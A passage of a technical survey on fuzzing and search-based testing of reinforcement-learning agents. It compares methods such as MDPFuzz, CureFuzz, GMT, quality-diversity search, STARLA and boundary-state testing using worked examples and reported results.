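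The gap is probably larger than necessary. Subtracting a new sequence of 1,700 numbers from each of 1,000 stored ones takes under two million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second, so the 54 seconds must come from a more elaborate distance calculation or slow code. Comparing sequences would still take longer as the pool grows, however, while the density estimate would not.

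On a fast simulator, even the density estimate takes up a large share of the testing time. An episode of 100 steps needs roughly 200 density calculations, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz spent more time on these calculations than on running the agent in every task they tried except CARLA.

### Which starts the fuzzer keeps

If a mutated start doesn't crash, MDPFuzz compares its total reward r′ with its parent's reward r, and the density p′ of its state sequence with the threshold τ. It keeps the start if

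r′ < r or p′ < τ

The reward condition lets the fuzzer approach a failure in small steps, as it did in the MountainCar example. A fuzzer that kept only the starting states that led to crashes would have discarded the intermediate ones.

The rule sets no minimum for the drop in reward, so where the reward varies smoothly, the pool can fill up with seeds that score barely lower than their parents. Each one requires at least one extra episode, because the fuzzer has to run a shifted copy to measure the seed's energy. In CartPole, by contrast, all successful episodes score the same, so the reward condition never holds between two of them, and only the density condition can add a seed.

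The density condition is meant to stop the search from narrowing. A fuzzer that follows reward alone can keep refining one kind of bad start and never explore another that initially earns more reward. In Pang and colleagues' test of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, the fuzzer using reward alone found hardly any new crashes after four hours and soon ran out of seeds. With the density condition added, it found 37 more over the following eight hours. This is one favourable case, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found no general benefit from the density condition in their replication.

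### Hard starts and weak policies

A more basic problem with the reward condition is that a low reward may reflect a hard start rather than a weak policy. In Taxi, every step subtracts a point, so if a mutation puts the taxi ten cells further from its passenger, even a perfect policy scores at least ten points less. MDPFuzz keeps such a start as a step towards failure, although the agent may be driving just as well as before.

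Let V*(s₀) be the highest total reward that any policy could expect from a start, and g(s₀) the amount by which the agent falls short of it. The reward the fuzzer observes is

r(s₀) = V*(s₀) − g(s₀)

The reward r can fall because the agent does worse or because V* is lower, so only g measures the policy's weakness. Suppose the agent scores 8 from a seed where the best possible score is 10, so g = 2. One mutation leads to a longer trip on which the best possible score is −5, and the agent achieves it. The reward condition keeps this start even though the agent made no mistake. Another mutation leads to an easier trip on which the agent again scores 8 but could have scored 12. The condition rejects this start even though g has doubled to 4.

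A fuzzer could use g to choose starting states if it knew V*, but nobody can calculate V* for a busy street in CARLA. A second policy can give a rough estimate of V*. Kang and colleagues use one to check the results. They count a crash only if a separately trained, more robust policy completes the task from the same start. This removes many unfair crashes from the count, but the fuzzer has already used episodes finding them.

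The argument for still following low reward is that agents tend to fail when the task is hard. Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, uses that tendency without using the reward. Before it starts, a person reads the task description and names the values likely to make the task hard. These are high initial speeds in CartPole, large obstacles in BipedalWalker and, in MountainCar, a start at rest in the middle of the valley, which is where the hand-written rule gets stuck.

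The method then spreads its tests evenly, with a preference for the hard values. It places each new test as far as possible from the nearest existing one. If a starting value can lie between 0 and 1 and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that goes at 0.5, which is 0.2 from its neighbours. With several dimensions, the method sets one value at a time, starting with the dimension that has the largest gap. By itself, this procedure favours the edges of the range, so a final mapping moves the edges onto the values that the person named. On average, the method needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a first failure.

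Lin and colleagues keep the even spread because difficulty doesn't reliably predict where a particular agent will fail. They cite earlier work by Eniser and colleagues in which an agent succeeded at a difficult version of a task and failed at an easier one. A fuzzer that tried only hard starts could miss such a failure. The failure is strong evidence against the policy, because the agent's success on the harder version suggests that it could have solved the easier one.

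## How do fuzzers look for different kinds of failure?

A fuzzer that only counts crashes can score well by finding the same fault repeatedly. The single fault in the hand-written MountainCar rule affects a strip of starting positions about 0.002 wide. A fuzzer that moves the start through this strip a millionth at a time could record about 2,000 crashes from that one fault. MDPFuzz is prone to this because seeds next to such a strip tend to have high energy.

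In tests by He and colleagues, MDPFuzz found an average of 183 collisions in ACAS Xu. When the researchers divided each dimension of the state space into 100 intervals, the collisions occupied only nine of the resulting cells. Repeated failures waste simulation time, and somebody has to analyse them.

Developers want a list of distinct faults, but a fuzzer can't detect faults directly. It records where an episode started, which states the agent passed through and how the episode ended. Each method for finding varied failures uses some part of that record to tell one kind of failure from another, so the same crash can count as new under one method but not under another.

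### CureFuzz and the prediction error

The simplest measure of novelty is the number of visits to a state. It works in Taxi, where all values are whole numbers. With continuous positions and speeds, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is one. MDPFuzz avoids this problem with its density estimate. CureFuzz (He et al., 2024) uses random network distillation, which Burda et al. published in 2019 to help agents explore during training.

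The technique needs two small neural networks with the same structure. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P learns, during the test, to reproduce T's output for every state the agent visits. The novelty of a state s is the squared error

n(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

and the novelty i of an episode is the average of n(s) over its states. T's outputs have no meaning in themselves. They only give P something to learn, and P gets to practise only on states that have come up.

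Suppose each network has a single output and the state is one number. The values below are invented. Between "before" and "after", P has trained on many episodes that pass through 0.30 and none that reach 0.31 or 0.90.

| State | T | P before | Error before | P after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.0001 |
| 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
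| 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The error at 0.31 falls even though no episode went there, because T is continuous and gives neighbouring states similar outputs. Once P has learned T at 0.30, it is roughly right at 0.31 too. *Learning from the Test*, which reuses this measure, explains why giving each state a random label wouldn't work in place of a random network. Neighbouring states would have unrelated labels, so P couldn't generalise from one to another, and a state beside a familiar one would look as new as one far away.

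The table also shows a weakness, which is that a state's error depends partly on how far apart the two networks happened to start. All three states are equally new at the beginning, yet their errors range from 0.25 to 0.50. CureFuzz also updates P after every state, so by the end of an episode P has already trained on the episode's earlier states. A robot that stands still for 200 steps will therefore tend to get a low average error, even if no earlier robot stood in that spot.

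To choose the next seed, CureFuzz combines novelty with two other quantities in a new formula for energy:

E(s₀) = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

Here r is the total reward, i is the novelty, and d is the distance between the final state of the episode and that of a second episode from a slightly shifted start. The weights are α, β and γ. He and colleagues take a low reward as a sign that a crash is likely nearby, and a large d as a sign that small changes to the start lead to different outcomes. As in MDPFuzz, the chance of selection is proportional to energy. The total can be zero for MDPFuzz in CartPole, but it can't be zero here because the exponentials are always positive.

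The weights strongly affect which seeds the fuzzer picks. For example, one MountainCar seed might be familiar (r = −131, i = 0.1) and another unusual (r = −122, i = 2). Without d, their energies are 4.8 and 10.8 when α = 0.01 and β = 1, so the fuzzer picks the unusual seed 69% of the time. Raising α to 0.05 changes the energies to 700 and 453, and the fuzzer then picks the familiar seed 61% of the time because its reward is nine points lower. Reward sizes differ between tasks, so an α that works well in one simulator may be useless in another.

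After each run, CureFuzz keeps a start that didn't crash if its novelty is above a fixed threshold or its reward is below its parent's. *Learning from the Test* instead compares novelty with the average in the seed pool, so the tester doesn't have to guess a threshold, and it replaces low reward with the gap between the agent's reward and a second agent's. A start that is hard for both agents is then no longer kept just because its reward is low, which partly solves MDPFuzz's problem with hard starts.

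He and colleagues ran CureFuzz on the same agents as Pang and colleagues had used, for twelve hours at a time and five times each. They compared it with MDPFuzz and with GMT, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*. The average numbers of crashes were:

| Agent | MDPFuzz | GMT | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
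| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

Without its novelty measure, CureFuzz did worse than MDPFuzz in every environment except BipedalWalker. So in this comparison, which has no random-testing baseline, searching for unfamiliar episodes increased even the total number of crashes found.

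It is harder to tell whether CureFuzz found more kinds of crash than MDPFuzz. For the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz's crashes occupied 89 cells of the finest grid, and MDPFuzz's occupied 30. On a coarse grid with five intervals per dimension, CureFuzz's crashes occupied 10 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 9. CureFuzz clearly spread its crashes more widely at small scales, but there is hardly any difference if kinds of failure are defined broadly.

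### SeqDivFuzz and early stopping

CureFuzz runs every episode to the end before it measures novelty. SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, estimates novelty during the run and stops episodes that look redundant. Kang and colleagues, who included SeqDivFuzz in their comparison, describe its main parts as a Siamese network, a set of stored "golden" sequences and a voting rule.

A Siamese network consists of two copies of one network, f, with identical weights. Each copy turns a sequence of states into a short list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists

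D(τ₁, τ₂) = ‖f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)‖

measures how different the sequences are. Training adjusts the weights so that similar sequences get similar lists. While the agent is acting, SeqDivFuzz compares the states so far with the golden sequences. The voting rule, which Kang and colleagues call k-voting, then determines whether the episode continues or the fuzzer moves on to another seed.

The possible gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the fuzzer stops a share q of all episodes after a fraction f of their length (an ordinary number here, not the network). An average run then takes 1 − q(1 − f) of the usual time. If the stopped episodes include a share m of the crashes that would have happened, the number of crashes per hour changes by a factor of

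(1 − m) / (1 − q(1 − f))

Stopping therefore raises the count only if m is less than q(1 − f). A fuzzer that stops half its episodes after a fifth of their length saves 40% of the time, so its count rises if it discards fewer than 40% of the crashes. This calculation leaves out the time the network itself takes. A tester who cares only about variety could accept a larger loss if the discarded crashes were repeats.

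Episodes that begin alike may not be redundant. The hand-written MountainCar rule reaches the flag from a starting position of −0.525 but not from −0.524. For the first twelve steps, the two cars are about a thousandth of a unit apart and almost motionless, so a network that compared them would probably classify the second episode as redundant. Stopping that episode would discard the only failure of the pair. Early stopping is riskiest near the edge of a failure region, where two episodes can look alike for a long time before they separate. A reward-guided fuzzer does much of its searching in this area.

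*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IIFuzzing, which learns to recognise "inert" sequences, those that won't end in a failure, and stops them early. On four common test set-ups, it found between 16.7% and 54.5% more failures than a recent fuzzer in the same time, and the failures were more varied. The approach suits the MountainCar pair better, since it doesn't stop an episode merely for resembling another. But its predictions come from patterns in earlier runs, so a failure that develops in a new way might look inert until late in the episode.

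### GMT and generated starting states

Mutating a seed always produces a starting state close to that seed. GMT, the method by Li and colleagues, instead generates complete starting states with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. GMT appears as G-Model in later comparisons.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the usual design, training takes a real example x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

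x_k = √a_k · x₀ + √(1 − a_k) · ε

The number a_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k grows, so the example disappears into the noise. The network receives x_k and k and learns to estimate ε. For example, if x₀ is a MountainCar start of −0.5, a_k is 0.64 and ε is 1.2, then x_k = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.32. If the network correctly estimates ε as 1.2, the equation can be solved for x₀, which gives −0.5. To generate a new start, the model begins with pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

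GMT first trains such a model on ordinary data from the task. It then uses the model to generate starts, runs the agent from them and measures how much the final states differ from earlier ones. It rewards the model for larger differences as training continues, so the model gradually produces more starts from which episodes end in unfamiliar ways.

A generator has an advantage when the parts of a scenario depend on one another. Random noise added to the positions of 100 vehicles may push some of them off the road, whereas a model trained on real layouts can learn that cars belong in lanes. Li and colleagues present valid test cases as a strength of the method, but the tuning somewhat undermines validity because it rewards the generator for leaving the ordinary starts it learned from. In Cooperative Navigation, He and colleagues found that GMT's crashes tended to have agents near the boundary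 of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. GMT still scored better on the fine grid, where 185 crashes occupied almost as many cells. The cells are so small that nearly every crash counts as distinct, so the measure adds little to the total number of crashes.

Using only final states is also a limitation. It works well for the hand-written MountainCar rule, whose failures all end in the same spot. But a car can hit the same wall because it turned too late or because it braked too gently, and the two collisions may end in nearly the same state. He and colleagues criticize GMT for this, since their agents often go through hundreds of states before the last one.

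Li and colleagues evaluated the method on five benchmarks that included driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games, where it found more varied failures than the best earlier methods. In later tests by He and colleagues, GMT found more crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five agents. The drawback is that the generator has to be retrained on each new round of results.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a model that takes the initial state of a traffic intersection and directly generates possible trajectories in which the car under test collides with another vehicle. The aim is to learn the whole distribution of failures rather than to collect as many separate failures as possible.

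### Quality-diversity testing

CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and GMT all use a network to determine what makes an episode different, while in quality-diversity testing a person decides this. Mazouni and colleagues adapted the idea from evolutionary robotics, where researchers use it to find, for example, many different ways for a robot to leave a maze.

The tester picks a few numbers, called behaviour descriptors, that summarise how the agent went about the task. Together they define a behaviour space. For LunarLander, Mazouni and colleagues used the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For BipedalWalker, they used the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, averaged over the episode. For Taxi, they used the number of actions before the pick-up and the number between pick-up and drop-off.

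An algorithm called MAP-Elites then divides the behaviour space into cells and looks for the worst-scoring start in each. If b(x) is the cell that start x leads to and r(x) the total reward, the goal for every cell c is

x*(c) = the start x with the lowest r(x) among those with b(x) = c

A small version for LunarLander might have six cells, with three landing zones and two touchdown speeds. Suppose the first five tests go as follows:

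1. A random start leads to a slow touchdown in the centre and a reward of 240. The cell is empty, so the start goes in.
2. A mutation of it also lands slowly in the centre, with a reward of 210. This is lower, so it replaces the first start.
3. A mutation of the second start lands slowly on the left, with a reward of 230. That cell is empty, so the start goes in although its reward is higher than its parent's.
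4. A mutation of the third start comes down fast on the left and crashes, with a reward of −80. It fills another empty cell.
5. A mutation of the fourth start also crashes there, with a reward of −60. The cell already has a lower score, so the new start doesn't go in.

| Touchdown | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 230 | 210 | empty |
| Fast | −80 (crash) | empty | empty |

A fuzzer guided only by reward would have discarded the third start, which led to the crash. In the standard form of MAP-Elites, each filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent. The fast-left cell therefore supplies one in three parents on average, however many crashes happen there, so the search keeps returning to the other cells.

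The rule can also discard a functional fault, such as running a stop sign, if a lawful episode with a lower reward falls in the same cell. A tester can avoid this by logging every failure separately.

Mazouni and colleagues tried MAP-Elites with a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and also novelty search, which ignores reward and favours starts whose behaviour is far from that of its three nearest neighbours. Each method had 5,000 tests, so even a perfectly even spread would have put only two in each cell. The table gives the number of failures compared with random testing, over ten repetitions:

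| Method | BipedalWalker | LunarLander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |

Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. In LunarLander, failures from MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but in BipedalWalker and Taxi there was no clear difference. Novelty search found more falls in BipedalWalker, but the robot failed in about the same number of ways.

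How varied the LunarLander failures appear also depends heavily on the stand-in. Failures from the quality-diversity methods covered many more cells than those from random testing, but their final states were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues interpret this as the craft first touching down in many different places and then hitting its body on the same edge of the landscape. By GMT's measure, many of those failures would have been repeats. A developer trying to fix the landing would probably want to see the different touchdowns, while a single example could be enough for one trying to identify dangerous terrain.

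The main drawback of the approach is that someone has to choose the descriptors. With four different pairs of descriptors for BipedalWalker, the advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing varied from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search, which does not use reward, found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. All of these descriptors came from earlier research on the task. He et al. left a related tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because they had no ready-made descriptors for their more complex simulators and lacked the expertise to design them.

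Which cell a start falls into also depends on the agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note that most policy-testing methods produce test suites tailored to the policy under test. After retraining, a start that used to cause a hard landing on the left may cause a soft one in the centre, so the tester has to run the whole collection again to see which cells it still covers. Randomness in the simulator causes a similar problem, because the same start can land in different cells on different runs. Mazouni and colleagues avoided this in their first experiments by fixing the random effects. They develop the approach further in a journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*.

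Recent work combines these techniques in other ways. *DiCriTest*, a method for generating test scenarios, measures both the scenario and the agent's behaviour, and uses the results to switch between small changes to known scenarios and a wider search. On five agents, it improved the generation of critical scenarios by an average of 71%. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2026) also treats the testing of agents as a search with several objectives. *EMBERS* (2026) applies a rule close to the best-in-each-cell rule to AI systems that carry out online research, but selects tests by the number of steps the system takes instead of by low reward. It keeps an input that doesn't cause a failure only if the system took more steps than on any earlier such input in the same category.

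### Time per test

All four methods take time that random testing would spend on more episodes. Kang and colleagues gave each one twelve hours on the same hardware, and dividing that time by the number of test cases gives the average seconds per test:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.07 | 0.10 | 18.2 |
| CureFuzz | 0.50 | 0.49 | 19.5 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 0.50 | 5.8 | 20.9 |
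| GMT | 0.17 | 0.43 | 18.2 |
| Quality-diversity | 0.10 | 0.33 | 19.9 |

CureFuzz was surprisingly slow in Kang and colleagues' runs. It took about 0.4 seconds longer per test than random testing, which they attribute to training the networks. He and colleagues had measured only 0.005 to 0.011 seconds of analysis per test, far less than for MDPFuzz, but their measurement left out the time spent running the agent, and CureFuzz needs an extra episode to calculate d. On BipedalWalker, an extra episode would account for about a quarter of the difference.

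SeqDivFuzz performs worst on BipedalWalker. It cuts episodes short to save time, but a full episode there takes a tenth of a second, and SeqDivFuzz takes almost six seconds per test. It found fewer than a hundred crashes, though they came from more varied starting states than the crashes found by any other method.

In CARLA, the methods add at most about three seconds to an 18-second test. Looking for variety there reduces the number of episodes a tester can run in the same time by at most 13%, compared with 98% for SeqDivFuzz on BipedalWalker.

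## How can a tester search over whole trajectories?

The fuzzers described so far may examine a whole episode, but they change only its start, so the tester has little control over what happens later. If a car crashes after 300 decisions, a small shift in its starting position may send it down a different street, away from the situation that led to the crash. Other methods work on the sequence itself. Some recombine recorded episodes into new ones that look likely to fail, while others first find dangerous situations and then place the agent in them.

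### Evolving recorded episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues recombine episodes in STARLA, short for Search-based Testing Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents. STARLA is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, recombines and alters the better ones, and repeats. Each candidate is a complete episode, written as a list of states and actions. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the agent from 1,500 random starts to get the first population.
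2. Train a classifier on these episodes, and on others from the agent's training, to estimate whether an episode contains a functional fault.
3. Score every episode in the population.
4. With a probability of 75%, splice two episodes to make two new ones (crossover). Occasionally alter one state in an episode and run the agent onward from there (mutation).
5. Keep the best episodes and return to step 3, for up to ten generations.
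6. Run the suspicious episodes in the simulator and keep those that fail.

Crossover takes little compute because it needs no simulation. On average, a search on CartPole ran only 128 mutated episodes and left 5,313 suspicious episodes to run at the end.

### Grouping states and predicting faults

Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so two episodes rarely share a state at which to join them. STARLA therefore groups states by the agent's own estimates. Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects after action a in state s, and the group of a state is

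φ(s) = (⌈Q(s, a₁)/d⌉, ⌈Q(s, a₂)/d⌉, …)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets the width of the groups. With d = 1, CartPole states with Q-values (12.3, 14.8) and (12.9, 14.1) both fall into group (13, 15). Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the agent chooses the same action throughout a group, but rounding breaks this rule. States with Q-values (14.3, 14.6) and (14.6, 14.3) share the group (15, 15), although the agent pushes the cart in opposite directions.

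The classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees. Its input is a list of yes-or-no values that record whether the episode visited each group, but not the order of the visits.

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the width d. At the finest setting, CartPole had 195,073 groups and the classifier was right 63% of the time. Always answering "no fault" would have done slightly better, since about 35% of the episodes contained a fault. With d = 1 there were 1,035 groups and accuracy was 97%. With d = 100 there were only four groups, and accuracy fell to 77%.

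For MountainCar, Zolfagharian and colleagues chose d = 500, which left 93 groups and gave 99% accuracy. This setting is odd, because no MountainCar episode should score much below −200, so accurate Q-values would all fall into one group. Since there were 93, the network's estimates were probably wrong by hundreds or thousands. A policy can still work with such estimates if they rank the actions correctly. Zolfagharian and colleagues also found that states in the same group tended to be physically similar.

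The classifier sees complete episodes, which makes its high accuracy less impressive. It can recognise a fault from the final states without having to predict it. A spliced episode takes its ending from a recorded one, so if the recorded episode ended in a crash, the classifier will probably label the spliced one faulty too.

### Scoring, splicing and mutation

STARLA gives each episode e three scores and tries to lower all of them:

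f₁(e) = total reward

f₂(e) = 1 − P(fault | e)

f₃(e) = the average gap between the probabilities of the chosen action and the next most likely one

If the agent gives one action a probability of 0.52 and the other 0.48, the gap is 0.04. When the average gap over an episode is small, a slight disturbance could easily change the agent's decisions.

The reward score is a poor guide to faults in CartPole. The oracle counts a fault only if the cart travels more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. An episode in which the pole soon falls over also earns little reward, but Zolfagharian and colleagues treat that as normal behaviour. The classifier can distinguish these two endings.

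For a crossover, STARLA picks a parent episode, favouring those with low scores, and chooses a random step in it. It then looks for another episode that visits a state in the same group and swaps the parts of the two episodes that follow the matching states. For a mutation, STARLA slightly alters a recorded state, for example by making the pole lean a little further, sets the simulator to that state and lets the agent continue. The mutated episode keeps the recording up to the change, and the simulator and policy produce the rest.

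### A splice that the policy can't produce

The hand-written MountainCar rule, which leaves the engine off below a speed of 0.0001, shows what can go wrong with crossover. It reaches the flag from a start of −0.525 (episode A) but gets stuck from −0.524 (episode B). For simplicity, suppose two states match if their positions agree to the nearest 0.01 and their velocities to the nearest 0.001. A crossover at step 5 can then join the start of A to the end of B:

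| Step | Episode A: position, velocity | Episode B: position, velocity | Splice taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52500, 0 | −0.52400, 0 | A |
| 4 | −0.52490, 0.000041 | −0.52397, 0.000012 | A |
| 5 | −0.52485, 0.000051 | −0.52396, 0.000015 | B |
| 12 | −0.52426, 0.000105 | −0.52380, 0.000030 | B |
| End | Flag | Stuck | B |

The spliced episode starts at −0.525 and ends in failure. Every action follows the rule, since the car is always slow enough for the engine to stay off. But the jump between steps 4 and 5 is impossible, because it is about 18 times as far as the car can move in one step. In a real run from −0.525, the engine comes on at step 12 and the car escapes.

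Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode valid if the simulator's transition rule allows every state to follow from the start, and executable if the policy chooses the recorded action each time. Crossover guarantees neither property, so STARLA runs the suspicious episodes at the end to check them.

But that final check is lenient. When the agent chooses a different action from the one in the splice, STARLA replaces the agent's observation with the spliced state and has it choose again. STARLA rejects the episode only if the action still differs. In the MountainCar example, the rule chooses to accelerate at step 12, but leaves the engine off when given the spliced velocity of 0.000030. If the tester substitutes the spliced state at every mismatch, the car rocks gently at the bottom until step 200, and the check confirms a failure that the undisturbed policy would never have had.

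Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacement by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the states are very similar. In MountainCar, 99% of the replaced pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and positions in MountainCar are much larger than velocities. The distance calculated from the raw numbers is only about 0.04 for two cars at position −0.5 moving at full speed in opposite directions. A stricter tester could run the agent from the splice's starting state and count only what happens without interference.

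### STARLA's results

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two deep Q-networks trained with Stable Baselines, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The CartPole agent kept the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200. In their version of MountainCar, the fault was crossing the left-hand edge, not failing to reach the flag. They compared STARLA with random testing over the same number of executed episodes, with and without counting the 1,500 that formed the first population:

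| Task | First population counted? | Episodes | STARLA faults | Random faults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | No | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| CartPole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| MountainCar | No | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| MountainCar | Yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

The differences were statistically significant, but even random testing found a fault in a third of CartPole episodes and in 13% of MountainCar episodes. Because the agents failed this often, the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

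Splicing also made STARLA's fault predictions much less reliable. STARLA ended an average MountainCar search with 2,809 episodes that it predicted would be faulty, but it found only 466 faults in all. At least five in six of these predictions were therefore wrong, even though the classifier was 99% accurate on recorded episodes.

Two methods can run the same number of episodes but take different amounts of time. An average STARLA search took 65 minutes on MountainCar. Random testing could run about 55,000 episodes in that time at the speed Kang and colleagues measured, although their hardware was different. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing may outperform STARLA on a fast simulator, and they recommend STARLA for slow ones.

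The faulty episodes can also be turned into readable rules. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate them from ordinary episodes, with a median precision of about 99% on CartPole and 96% on MountainCar. One rule describes a cart near the right-hand edge with its pole leaning sharply right. The agent can save the pole only by driving off the track. A developer can learn from the rule what state the agent ends up in, but the agent must have made its mistake earlier, when it could still recover.

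### Later work on predicted episodes

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, apply a similar search to teams of agents. They look for episodes in which the agents' rewards x₁, …, x_N are unevenly shared, according to Jain's fairness index:

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N (x₁² + … + x_N²))

The index is 1 if all agents earn the same reward, and 2/3 if two of three agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing. FairTest keeps crossover, and Wang and Xie acknowledge that a spliced episode may not be a real trajectory. They run the spliced episodes after the search, as STARLA does.

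STARLA found only 23% to 55% as many fairness failures as random testing across six combinations of task and training method. It wasn't designed for this, but the result shows that its advantage doesn't automatically carry over to fairness testing. FairTest found four to thirteen times as many failures as random testing.

That lead is hard to interpret because the budgets don't seem to match. Each method officially had 18,000 episodes, but FairTest starts each of its three rounds by running 7,500 random episodes, 22,500 in total, and then filters them. In a foraging game it reported 20,592 failures, which is more than the official number of episodes. In a pursuit game, removing the filter cut the count from 4,523 to 1,046, not far above the 883 from random testing, so most of the advantage in that game came from filtering, which uses the extra runs.

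Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, avoid splicing altogether. They train a world model, a network that learns to predict how an episode unfolds, on the step-by-step log of the agent's training. Given a new start, the model predicts the agent's action, then the next state, and so on to the end. At each step t it also estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

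score = Σₜ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) dₜ yₜ

Suppose an episode has three steps, with end probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and failure probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The chances of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. The method averages the scores of several imagined episodes for each start and runs only the most promising starts in the simulator.

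Using the same number of simulator runs as the best earlier predictor, Xu and colleagues found 29% more new failures in a parking task, 22% more with a humanoid robot and 79% more in a driving simulator. An imagined episode can be wrong too, but the simulator then runs the agent from an ordinary starting state without interference.

Their work also showed that training records can misrepresent the finished agent, which may succeed in an episode that failed halfway through training. When they reran 4,547 recorded parking starts, 71 failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. STARLA partly allows for this by drawing more of its classifier's examples from late in training.

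### Boundary states

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, start from a solution to the task rather than from the agent's own episodes. They find this solution with a depth-first search, which follows a sequence of actions until it succeeds or fails and backtracks after each failure.

Suppose a video-game character is running towards a pit. The search first keeps the character running, and it falls in. The search then goes back one step and tries a jump, but it is too late to clear the pit. It goes back further until a jump works, then continues to the end of the level. The successful sequence is the reference trace. The state just before the jump is a boundary state, from which success is still possible but a wrong action can make failure unavoidable.

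Boundary states make good tests because the reference trace shows a way out of each one. Tappler and colleagues replay the trace up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent, and check whether it survives the next 40 steps. They also test from states slightly before and after the boundary on the same trace. In a third set of tests, they go back k steps and try every sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With five actions and k = 2, this gives 25 tests per boundary state. Some of these sequences may leave the agent with no escape, so a failure in this set is weaker evidence against the policy.

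The search covers only the dangers along one route. Mazouni and colleagues point out that it can take a lot of computation and may find no boundary states. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that the computation required grows quickly with the number of actions. Nothing in the procedure requires policies to choose at random, although Zolfagharian and colleagues say it works only for those that do. Tappler and colleagues define their policies as deterministic.

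### Fuzzed action traces

Tappler and colleagues also use the reference trace to seed a fuzzer. They keep only its actions, then insert, remove, change or append short sequences of actions. They sometimes join the start of one action list to the end of another. Unlike STARLA, they run every new list in the simulator, so the resulting states can always occur there. The actions needn't match what the agent would do, because the traces are used only to reach varied states and to set a standard for comparison.

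The fitness of a trace is a weighted sum:

F = 2 × new states visited + 1.5 × positive reward + 1 × (1 − size of negative reward)

with each quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The fuzzer keeps the best trace from each of 50 generations. (The published formula for new states subtracts the two sets in the wrong order. The version here follows the accompanying text.)

Tappler and colleagues test the agent by playing the first 20 actions of a fuzz trace and letting the agent finish the level. They compare the agent's total reward with that of the complete trace, then repeat the test after 40 actions, 60 actions and so on. If the trace does better, the agent has missed a higher reward that was achievable from the state where it took over.

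*Learning from the Test* trains a second agent on the trajectories recorded during fuzzing, without further simulation, so the tester can compare the two agents from any starting state. Across five tasks, it found an average of 2,518 starting states per task from which the second agent earned more reward. It counted any difference in reward, however small, so many of these may matter little in practice.

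### Results on Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tested three deep Q-networks on the first level of Super Mario Bros. One could only run or jump fast to the right. Another could also run slowly in either direction, and the third could not move left but could press up and down. Each trained for up to 80,000 episodes.

At the boundary states, the two-action agent failed in 10% of tests and the agent with the up and down buttons in 38%. Most of its failures came later in the level, which agents reach less often in training. Tests just before or after the boundary also exposed failures at two boundary states where the basic tests had found none.

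The comparison between the agents may favor the safest one. The reference search used the same two actions as that agent, so the tests put Mario in situations that the agent was more likely to have met in training.

In the reward comparison, only the two-action agent trained for the full 80,000 episodes beat the fuzz traces from early in the level. After 20,000 episodes, none of the agents came close to the traces' reward. Across all agents and stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7, so agents with high rewards tended to be safer. There were clear exceptions, such as the safest agent at 20,000 episodes, which had the lowest reward of the agents at that stage.

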